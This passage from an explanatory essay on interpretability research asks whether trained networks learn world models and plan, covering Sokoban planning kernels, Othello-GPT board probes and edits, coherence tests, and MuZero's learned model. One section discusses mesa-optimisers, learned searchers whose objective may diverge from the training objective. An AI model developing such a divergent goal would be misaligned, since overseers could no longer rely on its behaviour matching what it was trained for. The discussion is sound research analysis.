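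The third term comes from *competition kernels*, which connect short-term channels for different directions so that the strongest direction on a square suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the plan for a much later push can persist.

The extension kernels also remove routes. When a route runs into a wall, the wall square gets a negative activation, and the same kernels that carry positive activation along a route carry the negative activation back. This weakens the route's last few steps, so another direction can have the higher activation.

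### A blocked route in numbers

In the puzzle below, the agent (R) should push the box (B) right to c2, walk round to c1, and push the box up onto the target (T). If the box goes on to d2, it can't reach the target.

```
3   #  #  T  #  #
2   R  B  .  .  #
1   .  .  .  .  #
    a  b  c  d  e
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the straight weight is 0.9, the turn weight is 0.5, and a route that reaches a wall leaves an activation of −2 there. To keep the arithmetic short, positive activations travel only forwards, negative ones travel only backwards, and each is passed on once. The example also leaves out the route that would grow back from the target. Activation moves one square per tick, whereas the real network's three layers can move it up to three.

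| Tick | Right at b2 | Right at c2 | Right at d2 | Right at e2 (wall) | Up at c2 | Winner at c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | right |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.50 | right |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −2.00 | 0.50 | right |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.99 | −2.00 | 0.50 | right |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.01 | −0.99 | −2.00 | 0.50 | up |

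At tick 2, the activation for going straight at c2 is higher than the activation for turning, so the route continues to d2 and reaches the wall at tick 4. The wall's −2 then spreads back along the route, lowering the activation at d2 to 0.81 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.99 and the one at c2 to 0.90 − 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.01. "Up", at 0.50, is now the strongest option at c2, and on the next tick the route reaches the target. The first push, right from b2, keeps its full strength because no negative activation reaches b2.

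The real network did much the same on a 20-by-20 board. A route growing back from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn, and it went straight because the straight kernels are stronger. It then turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative activation spread back to the junction, and the route took the other branch and joined the route growing from the box.

### Testing the account

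Taufeeque and colleagues first tested whether the path channels hold the network's memory of its plan. For one group of channels at a time, they replaced the stored activations with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, which removed anything accumulated over earlier moves. The share of medium-difficulty puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the other 37. To compare groups of equal size, they also tested random sets of 37 path channels, and the share fell by 41.3 per cent. Path channels therefore matter much more for memory, but the others matter somewhat too.

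In the second test, the researchers edited channels according to their labels on 10,000 moves and counted how often they could get the agent to make a different move. The last two rows repeat the 2024 probe results for comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
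| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for boxes | 82.5% |
| Probe direction for the agent | 20.7% |

The difference is small for boxes, where the margins of error (2.1 and 2.5 percentage points) overlap, but large for the agent's own path. A likely reason is that a probe combines every channel that helps it predict the agent's moves, including channels that correlate with those moves but don't cause them. Adding the probe's vector then changes many activations that have either no effect or the wrong effect on the agent's choice. The weak probe result in the previous section therefore understated how much the agent's behaviour depends on the plan for its own path. Even 53.2 per cent may be too low, because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't restrict the test to such moves.

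These edits confirm that the agent follows its plan. Three other experiments test how the network builds that plan. The first used a puzzle with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down. Both routes appear at first, but one becomes slightly stronger and suppresses the other within two moves. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. The network therefore compares alternatives, which the earlier probing work had not been able to establish. It compares them one square at a time, using activations that carry information from further along each route.

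In the second experiment, which used the blocked route on the 20-by-20 board, the researchers changed the negative activations near the wall to positive ones of the same size without changing the picture. The network then kept the route, and its plan ran straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on cases from 512 puzzles in which a planned step had lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative activation in short-term channels, such as competition, but did not rerun the test without those cases. The test also measured only whether the neighbouring step kept its activation, not whether the agent went on to push a box the wrong way.

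In the third experiment, the researchers changed the strength of the kernels that update the network's memory. The network was trained on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls). It solves the blocked-route puzzle at 20 by 20 but fails at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 because activation fades as a route gets longer. Multiplying these kernels by 1.2 let it solve the puzzle at sizes up to 40 by 40. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

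In the worked example, the straight weight is 0.9, so an activation of 1 fades to 0.12 after 20 squares. Scaling the weight by 1.2 raises it to 1.08, and the signal no longer fades. Scaling it by 1.4 raises it to 1.26, which also strengthens every mistaken route. For the large-board result, the researchers had to replace the network's original output layers, which are limited to ten-by-ten boards, with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. The probe agrees with the original output only 77.9 per cent of the time.

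An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels and six to eight agent channels in each of four more DRC(3,3) networks, which started from different random weights. All four had extension kernels like those of the first network, and most showed clear competition between directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, the automatic labels are imperfect, matching the hand-made box and agent labels on the first network with an F1 score of 0.74.

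The competition also appeared early. Within 19 million training steps, less than 1 per cent of the total, the average weight connecting each direction to itself had become positive, and the average weight connecting it to other directions had become negative. Later training only strengthened this pattern.

### How much of Sokoban do the kernels encode?

According to its title, the 2025 paper finds a transition model. The version published at the ICLR conference, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), more cautiously describes the kernels as encoding "part of a learned transition model". The paper's reason is that the kernels encode how each action changes a position. A channel for "right" can make the agent push right, and its forward kernel activates the square where that push puts the box, so together they link an action to its result.

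The kernels, unlike a representation of future moves, apply on every square and in every direction, including to pushes the agent never makes, such as the one from d2 in the example. For box movement, they therefore provide the evidence about rejected actions needed to show that the agent has a transition model.

The table compares the published evidence with what a complete model of a push would contain.

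| Fact about a push | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| The box moves one square in the direction of the push | Extension kernels encode this for all four directions |
| A wall stops the box | Negative activations keep routes out of walls |
| The agent must stand behind the box | A kernel that shifts box-down activation one square up |
| The agent ends up on the square the box has left | Not shown |
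| The agent can or can't walk round for the next push | Not shown |
| Moving one box opens or closes routes for another | Not shown, though routes stop next to boxes |
| The complete board after the push | Not shown |

The missing facts are often the difficult part of the game. In the worked example, the agent stands on b2 after the first push, and it can turn the box at c2 only because it can walk through b1 to c1. If c1 were a wall, the agent couldn't push the box up, but the turn kernel would still activate "up" at c2. The real network may have other kernels that prevent this, but the published account doesn't identify them.

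Interactions between boxes matter just as much, as in the corridor puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the network considers each box separately and has no unified representation of the state, and they can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Bush and colleagues found that decoded plans adjust when one box gets in the way of another, so the network must handle some interactions, but the extension kernels alone don't explain how.

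The researchers also argue that how the plan changes after each move is evidence for an internal transition model. When the agent or a box moves, kernels detect its new position in the next picture and delete the completed step. This is weaker evidence than the extension kernels, because the network deletes the step after it receives a picture of the result, which requires no prediction.

### Do the kernels carry moves or values?

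The same activations can also be interpreted as scores, because their strength determines which direction wins on a square and negative activation counts against a route. On this interpretation, the kernels pass values along routes rather than predict where boxes go. Taufeeque and colleagues themselves call the activations analogous to a value function.

An older architecture shows that the two interpretations are compatible. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, designed a network around value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that repeatedly computes

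Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) and V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a).

Here R is the reward, P the transition function and V the current estimate of a state's value. Q scores an action by its reward plus the discounted value of where it leads. Tamar and colleagues pointed out that computing Q on a grid is a convolution. Each channel holds the Q-values for one action, and each kernel weight is a transition probability multiplied by the discount factor γ.

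On the slippery grid from the second section, for example, a move right succeeds with probability 0.7. If γ = 0.9, the kernel for "right" would have a weight of 0.63 on the square to the right and 0.27 on the robot's own square. The kernel propagates values correctly only because it contains the transition probabilities. In the Sokoban network, too, a value has to travel from the square that a push leads to. So the kernels still contain information about moves, even if we call the activations values.

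Walls are a harder case. A real transition function specifies that a box pushed against a wall stays where it is. In Tamar and colleagues' grid example, the learned transitions can ignore obstacles as long as squares near them receive a negative reward. They note that these need not be the true rewards and transitions for the route to be good. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) criticizes the basic design for allowing every action in every state. The Sokoban network's negative activations at walls resemble these penalties. They keep routes out of walls by giving forbidden moves a bad score, but nobody has shown that the network predicts what would happen if the agent pushed anyway.

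The activations are also an unusual value function. In value iteration, values spread only backwards, from rewards to the actions that lead to them, while the Sokoban kernels spread activation in both directions. The activations don't measure a route's length either, although the agent loses 0.1 points for every step. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes for a box, one of 13 squares and one of seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. So the network normally finds short routes because they connect first, not because the activations rank finished routes by length.

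In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues settle for the description "sort of a value function". That seems right, and it may explain why the 2024 search for separate representations of the value of competing plans found none, since the same numbers hold both the plan and its score.

### What a sceptic can still say about reliance

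The reliance claim is that the planning computation uses a transition model, but the chess and probing experiments mostly tested representations of moves. The kernel work tests the claim more directly than any earlier experiment on the chess or Sokoban networks. The researchers identified weights that encode part of the rule for pushing boxes, and the network uses those same weights to build its plan. Strengthening the kernels let plans reach further, and reversing the sign of a wall's activation sent a plan through the wall. These results favour the reliance claim for box movement in this network.

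A sceptic can object that the kernels encode geometry rather than the effects of actions. A network can draw a line across a board using only information about which squares are neighbours, and the architecture already supplies much of that. As *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) explains for a related design, a convolution applies the same transition weights at every position, so the network needn't learn the rule separately for each square. Kernels that cover three by three squares also bias the network towards moves to a neighbouring square. In training, the network could have learned as little as which neighbour lies in each of the four directions and where to stop.

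The precursor to the Sokoban work gives this objection some support. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a convolutional network trained on pictures of correct paths to mark the path between two points in a maze. The network appears to mark dead ends as negative and the two end points as positive, then spread both marks from square to square until only the path remains positive. This resembles the Sokoban network's pruning, but the maze task has no actions.

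The best reply is that the Sokoban channels are tied to actions. Editing a box-right channel changes what the agent does, and training had to link that channel to the square on the right rather than the one on the left or above. That link is a fact about what an action does, even if it is simple and the architecture made it easy to learn. Sokoban can't fully separate learning what a push does from learning which squares are adjacent, because a pushed box always moves to the neighbouring square. A variant in which pushing right moved a box two squares, or diagonally, would be a better test. If the extension kernels learned the unusual displacement, adjacency alone could not explain it.

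The interventions also did not change the network's rule for where a push leads. Scaling a kernel changes only how far a route extends, and a mechanism that merely carried a signal would also fail over long distances if the signal were too weak. The wall experiment changed only what the network represented at particular squares. Nobody has yet shifted the kernel for "right" so that it points to a different square and tested whether plans go wrong in the way the altered rule implies. If they did, it would be hard to explain the planning without a transition model.

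Finally, the account is incomplete. Many individual extension kernels lack the clean pattern that appears in their average. Small changes, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes alter the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult puzzles, where a sceptic would expect learned rules of thumb about particular arrangements of boxes to account for much of the planning. The researchers studied only this architecture in such detail, so the result can't show that all planning networks depend on a transition model.

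### Is the network a learned optimiser?

The same researchers also claim that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one used in training, because training selects for good performance and doesn't specify what the model should search for.

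Under this definition, whether a network qualifies depends on its internal algorithm, not just its performance. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the optimising. Evidence from the weights is therefore the right kind. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the 2024 work, had already called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser when the evidence came mainly from its behaviour and from probes.

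The search part of the definition now has good support. The network extends several pieces of route, drops those that hit obstacles and selects between directions by comparing their activations. This search is local and doesn't list and rank complete plans, but the definition doesn't require a particular algorithm.

It is more doubtful that the network explicitly represents an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues point to the path channels as its learned value function, but these channels are also the plan, and the preference for connecting boxes to targets is spread across the encoder and the extension kernels. No separate component scores a finished plan. Activations rise along routes that connect and fall along routes that don't, which could count as representing the objective, but calling it "explicitly represented" is a stretch. On a strict reading, the network searches but doesn't fully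 meet the definition.

The researchers also report a difference, which they describe as benign, between the training objective and the learned one. The training reward penalises every step, but the path activations don't track length. This difference is weak evidence that the network has a goal of its own, because choosing the first route to connect usually finds a short one, and could equally be a method of finding short routes that takes little computation. The post on the maze network makes a more modest claim about a similar case. It calls that network "technically a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two points, but adds that the range of goals is too narrow to be very useful for studying more capable systems.

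## What does the Othello transformer show about board models without planning?

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learns to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Unlike the chess and Sokoban networks, which receive a picture of the board and learn to choose good moves, Othello-GPT receives only the list of moves, and its main version is not rewarded for playing well. It can therefore show whether a network builds a model of its world when its training gives it no reason to plan.

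### The game and the training task

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs flip to the mover's colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

The diagrams show the centre of the board early in a game. Black has played c5, White has replied c4, and Black now plays c3.

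```
      Before c3                After c3

6   .  .  .  .  .        6   .  .  .  .  .
5   .  B  B  B  .        5   .  B  B  B  .
4   .  W  W  W  .        4   .  B  B  W  .
3   .  .  .  .  .        3   .  B  .  .  .
2   .  .  .  .  .        2   .  .  .  .  .
    b  c  d  e  f            b  c  d  e  f
```

Black's new disc on c3 traps the white disc on c4 against c5 and the one on d4 against e5. Both turn black, so the move changes three squares. White's legal replies are now b4, c6 and e6. Othello-GPT receives only the list "c5, c4, c3", in which c4 is White's move. To predict the legal replies from an internal board, it has to represent the disc on c4 as black.

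The network has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which start occupied. Nothing in the input indicates that c4 is next to c5. Li and colleagues trained the main version on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. Because the moves are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, whether the move is good or bad. They trained a second version on tournament games from a collection of about 140,000.

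On games it hadn't seen, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version without any games that open with c5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

### Reading and editing the internal board

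Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47 per cent. Linear probes had a much lower error rate, but it was only slightly lower on the trained network than on one with random weights. For probes with one hidden layer, which can read more complex patterns, the error rate was much lower on the trained network. The last row of the table comes from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

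| Probe | Labels | Network | Lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | Random weights | 26.7% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | Synthetic | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | Random weights | 25.4% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | Championship | 9.4% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | Synthetic | 1.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Synthetic | 0.4% |

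The researchers then tested whether the network uses this board. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one disc changed colour, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. In the example, suppose they edit c4 back to white after Black plays c3. White's legal moves would then be c2, c6 and e6, so the network should stop predicting b4 and start predicting c2. If the edit did not affect its predictions, the network would make two errors, including b4 and omitting c2.

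Over 1,000 positions, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it made 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more striking because the network can't have learned the right answers for those boards from its training games. The edits had to cover several layers because later layers otherwise used information from before the edit. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour.

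Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Let s be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then s × p, with +1 for black. No weighted sum of s and p equals their product, so a linear probe can't combine them into a colour. In their tests, linear probes for black and white were about 75 per cent accurate, which is roughly the score expected from identifying the empty squares correctly and guessing the colour of each disc.

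With the new labels, accuracy reached 99.6 per cent, and editing became much simpler. Adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer changed a disc's owner and reduced the network's errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. Adding the vector for "empty" removed a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

The synthetic network therefore has a state representation that is learned and causal in the senses defined in the first section. But a probe can sometimes read a board that the network does not use. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions and found that even a network with one layer and one attention head predicts a legal move about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe could also read most of the board from one-layer networks, but editing that board representation did not steer their predictions. In the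 full-sized network, edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the predicted move, although probes were almost as accurate there as in any other layer.

### Updating a board is not the same as looking ahead

To track the board, Othello-GPT has to represent what each move changed. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to read which discs the latest move had flipped, and it reached an F1 score of 97 out of 100. When they subtracted the vector for "flipped" at one of those discs, the network tended to predict moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. It made 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 if the edit had no effect. Othello-GPT therefore contains information about the effects of moves, which is what a transition model consists of.

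Planning needs this information about moves that nobody has played yet. Let T be the rules of Othello, sₜ the board after t moves and aₜ the latest move. Tracking the game means finding

sₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

for the one move that appears in the list. A planner needs T(sₜ, a) for several candidate moves a, and T(T(sₜ, a), a′) for the opponent's replies a′. Before Black's second move, for example, a planner could compare the board after c3, which flips two discs, with the board after d3, which flips only d4.

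Othello-GPT's task requires only a small part of this. To predict that c3 is legal, the network must detect that a disc there would trap at least one opposing disc, which is a fact about a move that hasn't happened. It could find that disc in column c and ignore the diagonal through d4 until c3 appears in the move list. It doesn't have to represent the board that c3 would produce or White's replies to it.

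Othello-GPT may not even track the game by applying T repeatedly. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer doesn't compute recursively, and that working through a full game one update at a time would take about 60 layers. Othello-GPT has eight, so it must combine the effects of many moves at once. It does this for a list of past moves, and might not be able to use the same mechanism to simulate moves forwards from the current board.

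A separate program could still use the network as a simulator. It could add c3 to the list of moves, read the resulting board with a probe, then do the same with d3 instead. With a search procedure added, the combination would be a model-based agent whose transition model came from Othello-GPT. But the program would do the planning, and the network would process each candidate move as though a player had already made it.

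To test whether the network predicts such boards by itself, researchers could run it on "c5, c4" and try to read both the board after c3 and the board after d3 from the same activations. None of the Othello studies discussed here reports this test. It would need a baseline, such as the same kind of probe given only the current board.

### One board model or many local rules?

The edits show that the network uses its board model, but not how it computes that model or derives the legal moves from it. It could apply one general rule for trapping discs or combine many narrow rules that each cover a few squares.

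A 2024 analysis led by the researcher jylin04 supports the second view, describing the network as a "bag of heuristics". Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) cite an example from that analysis in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to a4 and the squares b4 and c4 are occupied, and then marks b4, c4 and d4 as the opponent's. This is a rule of thumb, because whether discs flip depends on their colours as well as on which squares are occupied.

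Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained at least 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced these rule-based neurons with the trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

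They also tested individual rules. A move to a given square can be legal because of a diagonal in one position and a row in another. The researchers switched off the neurons whose trees covered one such line. Outside the 16 squares in the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions where that line made the move legal, and in 8 per cent of positions where a different line did. The neurons are clearly specialised, but in most cases a good part of the prediction survived without them, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership through the game and don't reduce to rules of this kind.

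Nanda and colleagues also found evidence of shortcuts late in the game. From about the 30th move, the network sometimes has the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, and this happens more often as the game goes on. Few squares are still empty by then and most of them are legal, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the board still works in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 if the edit had no effect, so the shortcuts seem to operate alongside the board rather than replace it.

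Narrow rules alone are not evidence against a world model. The Sokoban network's kernels apply the same weights at every square, but Othello-GPT starts with 60 unrelated tokens and has to learn how the squares line up, so we should expect it to learn separate rules for separate lines. A programmer could also write a correct Othello program as a long list of cases. Whether the rules amount to a world model depends on whether they cover enough cases and agree with each other.

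Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system can have a real model of its subject even if its competence is spread over fragments that are each reliable only locally. He treats understanding as a matter of degree and calls this kind "fractured understanding". That term seems to describe Othello-GPT better than either "world model" or "bag of heuristics" alone, though it leaves open how well the fragments fit together.

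### Do the rules add up to a consistent board?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a coherent model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until each column holds 1,000. A program that chooses a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states because columns are rarely full.

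Two proposed tests look further ahead in the sequence of moves. In both, the network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each of its moves a probability above 1 per cent. *Compression* starts with two different move lists that lead to the same board, and the network should accept the same continuations after both. *Distinction* starts with lists that lead to different boards and checks whether the network separates the continuations that are legal on only one of them. Precision is the share of the network's separations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true separations that it finds.

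| Othello network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

According to the abstract, the models in all the domains studied are far less coherent than they appear. But the Othello network trained on synthetic games, which most of the interpretability work uses, passes the coherence tests almost perfectly. Whatever collection of rules the network uses, it behaves very much as if it had a single consistent board.

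The championship network's score of zero is harder to interpret. It learned to predict expert moves, so it may give a legal blunder a probability below 1 per cent, and the test then counts the blunder as a move the network classified as illegal. The order of moves could also carry information about the players, in which case it would be reasonable for the network to make different predictions for the same board.

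These objections don't explain a second test, in which Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones. With no replacements, the championship network completed every game legally. When they replaced 1 per cent of moves, only 66 per cent of its games were legal throughout, and when they replaced 10 per cent, only 5 per cent were. For the synthetic network, at least 97 per cent of games remained legal throughout. The championship network's board model therefore seems reliable mainly in the kinds of position that experts reach. That network also had far fewer games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that learning from strategic play damages the board model.

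The same paper includes a case closer to planning, using transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One, trained on shortest routes, found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and destination. A probe could read this model's current intersection 91 per cent of the time, but the model's compression precision was only 0.10. When random detours replaced 10 per cent of its turns, only 8 per cent of its routes remained valid.

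This looks like the stored routes in the grid example, since the network finds good routes without a consistent map. Vafa and colleagues did not look for plans in its activations, and the network could have learned to produce short routes without comparing any. If researchers found that it forms and compares routes internally, it would be a serious candidate for a counterexample to the co-occurrence claim.

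### Does the network use the board to learn new tasks?

In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reach a more sceptical result for synthetic games. They argue that a network with a world model should rely on it when learning something new. They randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, then trained copies of an Othello transformer further on 100 labelled move lists at a time. If the network had learned a model of the board, its copies should give the same answer for any two lists that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards.

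A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the other scored 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore didn't improve the first score and lowered the second.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks instead group together boards that have the same legal moves. The networks' original training rewarded only legal moves. Every type of network they tested was more likely to give two different boards the same answer if the legal moves matched. When they trained Mamba, a network with a different architecture, to output the whole board, it often produced wrong boards that still had the correct legal moves.

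One objection is that random labels are an odd test of a board made up of separate squares, because two boards that differ by one disc are equally likely to get the same label or opposite labels. A network that stores each square separately would naturally give similar boards similar answers, so it would score badly at telling them apart even if it represented the board perfectly. The test also used only opening positions, all taken from different orderings of ten moves that lead to one common board.

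Results from the same paper support this objection. Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer to report which colour had more discs, a question that depends more naturally on the board. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer that started from random weights. On whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 per cent. Training on legal moves had evidently given the network information about the board that it could use for other tasks.

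The 2025 test is therefore better evidence about how networks learn than about what they contain. A network could represent the board accurately and use that representation to predict moves, yet still build more easily on other features during further training. Editing experiments are more informative about the reliance claim, which concerns what a trained network uses for its existing task.

### Other language models and chess

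Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Networks other than the original can therefore also learn the rules from move lists.

Their evidence for a shared board model is weaker. They looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's, and found similarities of 73 to 97 per cent on synthetic games. But two models could be similar because they learned the same rules of thumb. The models in this comparison had also seen only 20,000 games each, and their top predictions were still illegal 27 to 38 per cent of the time, so their similarity can't establish that they share an accurate board model.

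Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models to generate two moves in a row, which they describe as a way to investigate longer-term planning. With all the synthetic data, error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. The error rate measures whether the moves are legal, not whether the second influenced the choice of the first. A model can choose the first move without considering the second, add that first move to the game so far and then predict the next one.

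Chess provides a second case. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a transformer to predict the next character in written records of real chess games. Unlike Leela, this transformer never receives the board, but linear probes could still read the positions of the pieces from its activations, and editing that internal board changed the moves it predicted. The network also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps to predict their next moves.

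The chess result shows that a network can learn a readable and editable board from real games as well as random ones. It also shows that a network can model features of its data that are unrelated to the rules of the game, such as a player's skill, which isn't part of the board and doesn't affect which moves are legal.

### A board without a planner

Since nobody has shown that these networks plan, they are not counterexamples to the co-occurrence claim or the reliance claim. They do show that having a world model doesn't imply planning. The synthetic Othello network represents the board accurately and uses that representation to predict moves. Training it to predict the next item in a sequence was enough to produce the representation, and gave it no incentive to plan.

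This weakens one possible argument for the bridge principle. Researchers who find a state representation in a network that plans can't assume it developed to support planning, since the same representation appears in a network trained only to predict legal moves.

Neither the Othello studies discussed here nor Karvonen's chess study tests for look-ahead inside the network. There is little reason to expect it in the synthetic network, because the players in its training games choose at random among the legal moves, so working out what might happen later doesn't help to predict the next move.

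The championship and chess networks are better candidates for planning. Strong players choose moves for their consequences, so a network that worked out some of those consequences could predict the moves more accurately. As with Leela, though, it might also predict well by recognising typical positions.

The methods that Jenner and colleagues used on Leela would need some changes, because these networks store activations for each move or character in the list rather than for each square. But researchers can edit the internal board, which makes a more direct experiment possible. They could change one piece so that the strong move remains legal and only a later move in the same line stops working. If the network then became less likely to predict the strong move, and equally large edits elsewhere on the board had no such effect, this would be evidence that it looks ahead and uses its internal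 board to do so.

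## How far does MuZero plan with a model of its environment?

Unlike the Othello network, which has a board model but no known planner, DeepMind's game-playing agent MuZero was designed with both a model and a planner. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero searches through possible moves without being given the rules. The search is ordinary code, while the model is a neural network that learns from experience what moves lead to, and nobody specified what it should represent. Because its designers built in both parts, MuZero can't show whether a network that learns to plan will also learn a model, but it can show how much of the environment a model has to capture for planning to work.

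### Three learned functions and a programmed search

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of the game in three places. They told the search which position follows each move, which moves are legal, and when the game is over. MuZero replaces all three with learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The *representation function* h turns the observations so far (board positions or screen images) into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a proposed action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value. The superscript k is the number of imagined moves, so s² is the hidden state after two imagined moves.

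The robot on the grid from the first section illustrates one round of the search, called a simulation. Suppose its battery lasts only three moves, so the value of a state is the chance of reaching the charger in time, with no discounting. The search has run nine simulations from a1. To begin the tenth, it scores each move with the same rule as Leela's search, using the move's probability (P), visit count (N) and average value so far (Q), with c at about 1.25.

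| Move from a1 | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.50 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 1.25 × 0.50 × 3/6 = 0.71 |
| Right | 0.40 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.40 × 3/5 = 0.80 |
| Left | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1.25 × 0.05 × 3/1 = 0.19 |
| Down | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1.25 × 0.05 × 3/1 = 0.19 |

The search follows "right" and looks up s¹, the hidden state it stored when it first tried that move. Suppose the rule picks "right" again, a move the search hasn't yet tried from s¹. The program calls g(s¹, right), which returns a reward of 0 and a new hidden state s². It then calls f(s²), which returns a value of 0.95 and a probability for each next move. The program adds s² to the tree and updates the averages along the path, so the average for "right" from a1 rises from 0.50 to (4 × 0.50 + 0.95) / 5 = 0.59.

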